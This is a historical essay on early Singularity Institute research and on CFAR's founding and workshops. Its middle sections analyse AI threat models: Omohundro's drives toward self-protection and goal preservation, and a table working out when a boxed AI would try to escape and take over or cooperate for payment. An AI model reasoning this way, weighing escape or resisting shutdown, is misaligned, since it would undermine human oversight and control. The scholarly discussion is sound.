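Shulman and the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg argued in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), which they presented at a philosophy conference in Munich, that the speed of an intelligence explosion would depend on whether hardware or software was the last obstacle to human-level AI. If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as anybody can afford, leaving little to run copies. If software is the last obstacle, hardware will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas, so they will be able to run many copies once they find them. For example, if the software came fifteen years after the hardware for one copy became affordable, and computing power per dollar doubled every eighteen months, the same money would pay for about a thousand copies. In *Why early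 singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg concluded that an early explosion would probably be gradual and a late one sharp, and that the late one would be more dangerous because few people would be prepared.

Today's AI partly fits both cases. Developers spend heavily on computing to train a model, as in the hardware-limited case, but running a copy takes far less computing than training the model. The computers that trained it can therefore run many copies as soon as training ends, so even an early explosion could start with plenty of spare hardware.

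Salamon was right about copying, which lets companies serve one model to millions of people. Editing has turned out to be harder than she suggested. The leading models are large neural networks, and developers change their behavior mainly by training them further, which can have unintended side effects.

Forecasts of a very fast transition remain controversial. In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), Muehlhauser quoted the economist Robin Hanson's doubts about a "local" explosion, in which one small team finds a big innovation in AI software and its system quickly outgrows everyone else's. Hanson's objection still allows for fast change across the whole economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and a co-author at the research group Forethought, argued that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress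 in a few years. It also described dangers that Salamon's choice between a controlled and an uncontrolled explosion leaves out, such as new weapons and AI-enabled autocracies. An AI that reliably did what its owners wanted could make some of these dangers worse.

### Hanson's reply to the chapter

The Springer anthology printed a short response by Hanson, which a LessWrong user later reposted in full as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*. Hanson argued that the worries raised in the chapter had little to do with AI. He wrote that humanity's power has grown at an increasing rate throughout history, and that its values have changed faster when its power grew faster. People therefore see more change within a lifetime, and older generations increasingly share the world with younger, more powerful ones whose values they dislike. He illustrated this by quoting the chapter's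 warning about AI with "descendant" in place of "AI".

Hanson said that Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted much more than the modest success parents have always had in passing on their values. He called people who want this "value totalitarians". He compared them to political totalitarians, who will give up economic growth to keep control of society, because they would delay more capable descendants until they could completely control what those descendants cared about. He doubted that this was feasible, since transparent AI would have to be among the first kinds to work well, and either every team would have to agree on good values or the first successful team would have to stop all the others. He also feared the concentration of power this would require, but he thought the idea deserved consideration.

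The user who reposted the reply offered a quick answer on behalf of Muehlhauser and Salamon, while expecting theirs to differ. The user argued that one could also call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon our "child", but that would be no reason to treat it as one, so Hanson needed to show that AI would resemble descendants in the ways that matter. The user added that if designing a friendly AI counts as brainwashing, so does designing an unfriendly one, because the designers decide what the AI will be like in either case. Another commenter argued that human generations disagree about things like religion, not about whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computers.

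Yudkowsky and colleagues had already answered part of the charge in 2010. They wrote that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery, and proposed an AI that would do what people would ask for if they knew more and had thought longer. So they didn't want to freeze human values. But somebody would still have to decide how the AI worked out what people would ask for, and stop competitors from building something else, so their proposal doesn't resolve Hanson's worry about power.

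Since then, AI has developed in a way that favors Hanson on feasibility. The first widely useful general systems were neural networks, which have no component where a utility function could be written in, and several competing companies build them. Muehlhauser and Salamon's fear is still as reasonable, since they feared opaque systems like these. But the networks learn from human writing, so they have more in common with us than an arbitrary mind would, and perhaps "descendant" fits them better than it fitted the AI of the 2012 chapter. Nobody has settled the question the two sides were arguing about, which is whether such systems would keep humane values if they became much more powerful than people.

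### When an AI would rather cooperate

Salamon's third claim owed much to Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives" argued that AIs with very different goals would develop some of the same drives. The best known is the drive to acquire resources, which are useful for nearly any goal. An AI would also try to protect itself and keep its goals from changing, since it can't achieve a goal if somebody switches it off or replaces the goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009) is a transcript of the lecture he gave on the paper in March 2008.

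In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) accepted the drives but questioned what they implied for an AI that might defeat humanity but couldn't be sure of it. Such an AI has to compare the expected results of fighting, including the chance of losing, with those of cooperating. The less likely it is to win, the less reason it has to fight. *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, joint work with Salamon, applied this argument to early systems that hadn't yet learned the concepts needed to understand what their designers wanted. Salamon, who described the work as mostly Shulman's, presented it at the 2011 conference on general AI for which de Blanc and Rayhawk had also been preparing.

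In Salamon's talk, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, an AI confined to a box has an 80 percent chance of taking over the universe if it tries to escape and a 20 percent chance of being caught and shut down. If it cooperates, it gets a reward. It should try to escape only if

P(success) × U(takeover) + P(failure) × U(shutdown) > U(cooperation)

where U is the value the AI puts on each outcome. The following table uses her 80 percent and otherwise invented numbers. Takeover is worth 100 to the AI, and shutdown is worth 0. If people break their promise, the AI also gets 0.

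| The AI's goals | Value of the reward | Chance of takeover | Chance people keep their promise | Expected value of escaping | Expected value of cooperating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wants more | 0.0001 | 80% | 95% | 80 | About 0.0001 | Escape |
| Easily satisfied | 90 | 80% | 95% | 80 | 85.5 | Cooperate |
| Easily satisfied | 90 | 95% | 95% | 95 | 85.5 | Escape |
| Easily satisfied | 90 | 80% | 85% | 80 | 76.5 | Escape |

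The first AI values resources in proportion to their quantity, so a millionth of them is worth a millionth as much to it as a takeover. It would try to escape even with a one in 100,000 chance of success. The second AI would be nearly as happy with a small share as with everything, so people can secure its cooperation by offering it one. The last two rows show the limits Salamon described, where the deal fails because the AI becomes powerful enough or doubts that people will keep their word.

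Shulman therefore suggested building AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, and finding ways to make credible promises to them. Salamon added that small promises are easier to trust, especially if people can keep them quickly. Both sides could gain from such a deal, because most people would rather have half the universe for certain than flip a coin for all of it, and an easily satisfied AI would too.

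To explore how many AIs would be easily satisfied, Salamon imagined a family of AIs that each want copies of a certain genome, up to some maximum. If the maximum is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough. If it is about as many as the universe can hold, the AI will prefer a 10 percent chance at everything. If it is vastly larger, the AI may care most about the tiny chance that strange physics would give it access to far more resources than the known universe contains. A trillion times as much matter probably wouldn't make its physics experiments a trillion times more likely to succeed, so even this AI might accept a modest share for certain. Salamon took this as some evidence that most AIs would be fairly risk-averse, but the evidence is weak because she chose the family of goals for simplicity and nobody knows which goals a real AI would have.

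Later work has mostly supported the comparison itself. MIRI's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* presented a mathematical model in which agents trade only while trade gains them more than force would, and leave humans alone only if their goals give some value to the places where humans live. There is more doubt about whether real AIs will have Omohundro's drives. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh thought Omohundro had given strong evidence that AIs could have such drives, a weaker claim than that they very likely will. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise presented the argument that AI will seek power as depending on certain assumptions.

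In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a direct successor to Shulman's proposal, Thornley and MacAskill proposed training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. If it turned out to have bad goals, people could pay it not to rebel, to reveal that its goals were bad, or to do safety research. Salamon had hoped that AIs would turn out this way, whereas Thornley and MacAskill suggested training methods and were cautiously optimistic that they would work.

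They accepted the limit in the table's third row. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* explained that payment won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain to win. One reader objected that paying off the weaker AIs would remove the warning that a failed rebellion gives, so the first rebellion would be one nobody could stop. Forethought published a reply arguing that an AI that accepted payment to reveal its bad goals would give the same warning without the damage. That works only if some AIs take the offer and people believe what those AIs reveal.

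### Why unlimited goals can make choice impossible

Shulman's comparison assumes that an AI can calculate the expected utility of each option. Peter de Blanc proved that, for a large class of ideal agents, this number doesn't exist. His first version of the proof was in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), and he extended the result in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) to agents such as AIXI that interact repeatedly with their surroundings.

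Expected utility is a sum. The agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose it is considering an endless list of hypotheses with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which promise it utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. The sum is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which grows forever. If the promised utilities were 1, 2, 3 and so on, the total would be exactly 2, even though they too have no upper limit. So de Blanc had to show that some of the utilities always grow fast enough to cause trouble.

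De Blanc treated hypotheses as computer programs. Longer programs usually get lower probabilities, but the probabilities can't shrink arbitrarily fast, because he assumed that a computer can calculate a positive lower limit for each of them. The numbers that programs can produce grow much faster than the probabilities shrink. Even a short program can specify a number like 10^(10^10). Among the first *n* programs in a list, the largest number output by a program that stops will, as *n* increases, repeatedly overtake every function a computer can calculate. De Blanc used such numbers to construct infinitely many possible worlds whose utility is at least one divided by their probability, so each adds at least 1 to the expected utility sum.

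Experience can't rule out all of these worlds, because some match everything the agent has seen so far and deliver the enormous utility later. The agent can't avoid the problem through its choices either, because the worlds in the proof produce the same observations whatever it does. The expected utility of every policy is therefore infinite or undefined. If the agent's utility also has no lower limit, the sum also contains infinitely many terms of −1 or less and, like 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, has no definite total.

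The proof assumes that the agent gives every computable world some probability, subject to the lower limits just described. It also assumes that the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives, and that a program can find observations that guarantee any given level of utility, however high. De Blanc considered the assumption about perception perhaps the most questionable philosophically, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about their families.

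The result doesn't apply to an agent that gives up one of these assumptions. The agent could care about something other than its perceptions, in which case the outcome depends on the details. It could ignore some computable worlds, or have a utility function that no program can calculate. De Blanc thought the simplest solution might be to limit utility, which guarantees that the sum converges. This would also handle Pascal's mugging, the problem Karnofsky had raised with the institute's staff, at least in its extreme form. If utility can't exceed 100, a stranger's one-in-a-trillion promise is worth at most a ten-billionth of a unit, however much he offers. But the agent becomes nearly indifferent between outcomes close to the limit, and somebody has to choose where to set it.

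A limit doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studied versions of AIXI with many kinds of utility function and found that some have no best policy even when every outcome has a definite utility. For example, a button might give the agent 1/2 if it first presses it today, 3/4 if it waits until tomorrow, and 7/8 the day after. The agent always does better by waiting another day, but it gets nothing if it waits forever. The paper rules out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future can make only a small difference to the total.

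### What happens to a goal when the agent learns better physics

De Blanc's second problem arises even for agents with modest goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagined an AI that understands only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. Then the AI learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't basic objects with clear boundaries, and its new model may not include them. The AI now understands the world better but can't tell whether it is achieving its goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the agent's model of what exists.

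AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal is to maximize a reward signal, which it keeps receiving however much its theories change. De Blanc didn't like this solution because programmers care about what an AI does to the world, and the reward signal is only a stand-in that the AI may learn to manipulate.

He proposed translating the goal from the old model to the new one. The method assigns each state in the new model a probability of corresponding to each state in the old model. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. To find good probabilities, a program also builds a translation from the old model to the new one and adjusts both translations until the models match as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, the answer should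 be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also give the same predictions of what the agent will see.

His example was an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. After ten runs from random starting points, de Blanc's best translation was:

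| Square in the new corridor | Matching square in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect. But this goal is easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the end. If its goal had been to stand on the third square from the left, the same table would give square 4 a utility of 1 and square 3 only about a half, so the agent would go to square 4. That would be right if its programmers had wanted it one step from the right end, but wrong if they had wanted it two steps from the left. These were the same square in the old corridor, so there is no way to tell from the old model which they meant.

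De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said he meant it as a first step. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computing for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. His program also reached different answers from different starting points, so he had to pick the best. He suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, since an AI meant to serve human values might need to do the same.

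The theory of ideal agents still uses the approach he wanted to avoid. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* drops the reward signal but defines utility over the history of an agent's actions and observations. Such a goal remains usable however the agent's theory of the world changes, but programmers who care about atoms or people have to specify which observations would show that those atoms or people were as they wanted.

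## From hosting fellows to founding the Center for Applied Rationality

In the spring of 2011, while de Blanc and Rayhawk were preparing for their conference, the institute stopped asking volunteers to find their own projects and offered to train them instead. Murray announced the change on LessWrong in *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011), writing that the institute had learned a lot from more than a year of hosting fellows and wanted to try something different. He planned ten weeks of activities that taught mental skills. He thought the result would resemble what universities would offer if they really wanted to teach people to think.

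Murray didn't say that the fellowships had failed, and a month later Salamon (2011), in *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, called them evidence that such ventures could be fruitful. But the new plan addressed two of their weaknesses, the lack of structure and the difficulty of telling whether they worked. Boot Camp participants would follow a timetable six days a week, and Murray promised A/B tests, in which different people try different exercises and the organizers compare the results. One LessWrong reader objected that many people had come to the site because they disliked organized education. Another replied that unstructured plans had repeatedly worked out worse than expected, and well-run discipline better than expected.

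### The Minicamp and the Boot Camp

A reader calculated that ten weeks at army hours would come to 660 hours of training, and advised Murray to try the idea for a week first. The institute ended up doing so partly by luck, because the place it had rented for the Boot Camp came with a free week at the start. Salamon used it for a Minicamp in Berkeley from May 28 to June 4, 2011. She received 112 applications and admitted 25 people. The institute paid for their room, board and teaching, and offered some help with flights.

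The advertised teachers were Salamon, Muehlhauser and Divia Melwani. They planned sixteen three-hour sessions, with eight on rationality, five on social skills and three on existential risk. Participants practiced Fermi calculations, rough estimates made by multiplying a few simple guesses. They also learned to calculate the value of information, or how much it is worth to find something out before making a decision. For example, if a day spent trying out a job has a 10 percent chance of changing your choice, and the change would be worth $5,000 to you, the day is worth about $500. Muehlhauser taught body language and fashion, and Andrew Critch taught a session on learning to like the things one wants to do.

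The Boot Camp was much smaller, limited to ten participants. One participant, John Faben (2011), described its opening classes in *The first four days*. Murray taught meditation, which the group would practice for half an hour a day. The next day the group went out into Berkeley for "rejection therapy", in which people make requests they expect others to refuse, to become less afraid of asking. Faben tried to swap T-shirts with several people and asked for free ice cream in at least three shops. He was usually shy with shopkeepers but found the game easy, so he doubted it was helping him.

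Salamon's classes used trivia questions. In one game, everybody guessed the answer to an obscure question, explained their reasoning to the group and guessed again. Faben found that he moved too little toward other people's guesses, but he noted that the group didn't keep proper records. The camp had promised to measure which exercises worked, so this was a missed opportunity. In another game, players defended their guesses in a heated debate to learn what rationalizing feels like. Faben and his partner couldn't pretend to care about something they could look up in seconds, though he later thought he had caught himself rationalizing about other subjects. He got more from an exercise in giving the real causes of a belief instead of arguments for it.

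After four days he was enjoying living in a house with ten other bright people but doubted he would learn much from the lessons. Salamon replied that he might learn more if he tried the exercises wholeheartedly before judging them. She wrote that if the camp worked, it would be because participants actively shaped it. Her advice is sensible for a student, but it makes the teaching harder to evaluate, because the teachers can always blame a poor result on a student's attitude.

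The Boot Camp lasted nine weeks, one fewer than Murray had announced. Faben's first class was on June 8, four days after the Minicamp ended, and nine weeks from then is August 10, close to the planned mid-August finish. By late August the institute was describing the Boot Camp as nine weeks long.

### From intern to executive director

Muehlhauser said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he nearly didn't apply to the institute. He was living in Los Angeles and assumed he wasn't special enough to be even an unpaid Visiting Fellow, but Helm persuaded him to apply in a Skype call. He moved to the Bay Area in April 2011, taught at both camps, and spent more than a hundred hours working with the staff on the institute's first strategic plan. Salamon said she could not have held the Minicamp without him.

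The institute hired Muehlhauser as a researcher on September 1, the same day as Helm, according to an interview published by MIRI (2011). Muehlhauser (2015) recalled in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* that he was reluctant to give up research when the board asked him to become executive director that November. He had gone from first contact with the institute to running it in about nine months. A LessWrong reader asked whether it looked bad to appoint someone who had so recently been an intern. Muehlhauser answered that the institute put people where they could do the most good, regardless of how long they had been there.

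He also changed his mind about academic publishing, which the staff had told Karnofsky they were pursuing. In March 2011 he had urged the institute to publish in mainstream journals. By December he thought most of its work should appear as blog posts and working papers, since journal publication took four months to two years and required many hours of polishing. He left in June 2015 for a research job at Karnofsky's GiveWell.

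### A separate organization for rationality

The strategic plan proposed moving rationality training to another organization so that the institute could concentrate on Friendly AI. Muehlhauser explained that many people saw no connection between the two, and that a split would let them support whichever they preferred.

According to Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the new organization's articles of incorporation date from July 2011, during the Boot Camp, and name it the Feynman Foundation. The staff called it "Rationality Org" or "Rationality Group", and for a while the Center for Modern Rationality. They announced the final name, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), in MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012), and changed the legal name that July. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*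 (2012) described CFAR as "now-separate", and by then CFAR was preparing its own fundraiser.

CFAR gives 2012 as its founding year and names Salamon, Critch, Julia Galef and Valentine Smith (called Michael Smith in early announcements) as its four founders. All four taught at three more minicamps that summer, along with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. This time participants paid $650 for a long weekend or $1,500 for eight days. Salamon (2012), in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, warned that these prices were too low to sustain the camps. Two dozen people at a weekend camp would bring in about $15,600, and food and lodging for four nights, at $115 per person per night, would take about $11,000 of that. Preparing each camp also occupied about five staff for over a month, most of them paid $3,000 a month.

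In April 2012, as the two organizations were separating, several of the institute's staff were also working with Paul Christiano, then a research associate, on a free summer camp in mathematics and rationality for gifted high school students. They hoped the camp would help them find young mathematicians for the institute's own research.

### Why better reasoning might reduce existential risk

In a 2016 *New York Times* article that Rice and Naik quote, Jennifer Kahn reported that Yudkowsky had found that people couldn't think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011, Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome this.

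The argument starts from Salamon's earlier point that people must get an intelligence explosion right the first time. Muehlhauser said in his video that they must do this before they can run any experiments, on a subject that is uncertain, emotional and easy to get wrong. The outcome therefore depends on how many people can reason well about it without events to correct them. Salamon thought that practice could improve people's reasoning, and that some of those who improved would then do the research, pay for it or use their influence to help.

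For rationality training to reduce AI risk, the exercises must improve people's thinking, and the improvement must carry over from careers and trivia questions to AI risk, where nobody can check the answers. Some participants must also decide that AI risk deserves their effort, and their work must help. A participant might instead learn to negotiate a higher salary and do nothing about AI risk, or reason carefully and conclude, as Karnofsky had, that the institute was wrong.

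Salamon set aside nine hours of the Minicamp for existential risk and gave participants a chance to meet the institute's staff. One participant, a game developer at Valve, had suspected that the institute was a little like a religion. He came away thinking that it was good for humanity and had the right leaders, although he thought the teachers had said almost too little about AI. A camp could win supporters whether or not it made anyone more rational. Before the Minicamp, one LessWrong reader had predicted that people who benefited from it would be far more likely to donate for the rest of their lives. Another was uncomfortable with running a program for that purpose.

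### Evidence that the training worked

On the last day of the 2011 Minicamp, participants completed an anonymous survey, answering each question with a number from zero to ten.

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are you glad you came? | 10 | 9.3 |
| Will your life go significantly differently because you came? | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Has your epistemic rationality (the accuracy of your beliefs) improved? | 7 | 6.9 |
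| Are you more motivated to learn epistemic rationality? | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Have you become more skilled at modifying your emotions and dispositions? | 7 | 6.3 |
| Have you gained social skills? | 7.5 | 7.2 |

The second result surprised Salamon most. But people who have just spent an exciting week with new friends are poor judges of how much it will change their lives. One former Visiting Fellow had also expected his stay to change his life, but most of the effects faded within months. Other readers asked what evidence the organizers had that a Christian retreat couldn't produce as easily. Salamon said the scores were meant to show that people like the readers had enjoyed the camp. She wrote that anyone who wanted proof that it would change their life should wait, and that the organizers might never manage to provide it.

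Some participants reported more specific changes. One said he had started negotiating and saved more than $1,000 in a summer. The Valve developer practiced guitar for 415 hours in the following year, using Critch's advice on learning to enjoy it. These reports are harder to dismiss than a score out of ten, but they come from people who chose to write about the camp, and nobody knows what they would have done without it.

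The organizers planned a better test. Participants filled in a long survey about income, happiness, anxiety and relationships, as did a comparison group of applicants who had passed the first round of selection but not the last. Both groups were to repeat it a year later. Salamon had considered choosing participants at random but decided to take the 25 she most wanted, so if they did better over the next year, that might only be because she had picked people who were going to do better anyway. She recorded which rejected applicants had come closest to getting in, which would have helped a little. A former participant volunteered to run the follow-up, but when Salamon advertised the 2012 camps she still relied on the scores from the last day.

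CFAR ran a randomized trial in the summer of 2012, which removes that problem if the groups are large enough and people keep answering. The researchers also asked participants' friends to describe them, and followed other participants and a group of LessWrong readers whom they hadn't randomly assigned. Before the workshops, they interviewed people on intellectual topics and scored their reasoning. The scores were unreliable and took a lot of work, so the researchers didn't repeat the interviews afterward. This was a serious loss because the interviews came closest to testing what CFAR most wanted to teach. One of the researchers later admitted that CFAR should have shared the trial's results once it had them.

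A later study covered workshops from February 2014 to April 2015 and followed participants over time. Without a comparison group, such a study can show whether participants' lives improved, but not whether the workshop caused the improvement. Overall, there is good evidence that many participants enjoyed the training and found parts of it useful, but little that it improved their judgment about hard questions.

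### CFAR after 2012

CFAR grew quickly at first, running seven main workshops in 2013 and nine in 2014. It had 909 alumni by July 2017. In July 2015 it ran a three-week Summer Fellows program for MIRI, a more structured successor to the old fellowships. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, had doubts about CFAR's management and saw "only limited improvements" over two years. It thought the Summer Fellows program might be an exception, which had been fairly successful at recruiting MIRI staff. This recruiting record supports part of Salamon's case for CFAR, since recruits can help with AI risk even if the training taught them little.

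In December 2016 Salamon announced a new focus on AI safety, and at the end of the year she replaced Galef as president. From 2018, CFAR and MIRI ran workshops for computer scientists that combined rationality exercises with discussion of AI risk. CFAR held no fundraiser that year, after a controversy over how poorly a volunteer council had handled allegations of sexual harassment and manipulation against a member of the community. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR a final grant of $375,000, enough for about a year, and the pandemic soon halted CFAR's workshops. By June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it more than $3.5 million, according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*.

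In 2011, Murray hoped to begin a tradition of evidence-based training, with experiments to show which exercises worked best. Salamon later published her "low-quality thoughts" on why CFAR hadn't got further. CFAR is now mostly remote, with about eight part-time curriculum developers working on its workshops. It says it aims to give "rationality geeks" a place to trade notes about how their minds work and what seems to improve them.

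Some people from the Visiting Fellows years stayed close to this work. The institute hired Shulman as a researcher in 2011, after he wrote several papers for it as a volunteer. Sotala became a research associate in 2012, with two papers on digital minds about to appear in a journal. Blume, who had once looked after the fellows' computers, was on CFAR's board by 2022. De Blanc and Rayhawk are harder to trace after 2011.
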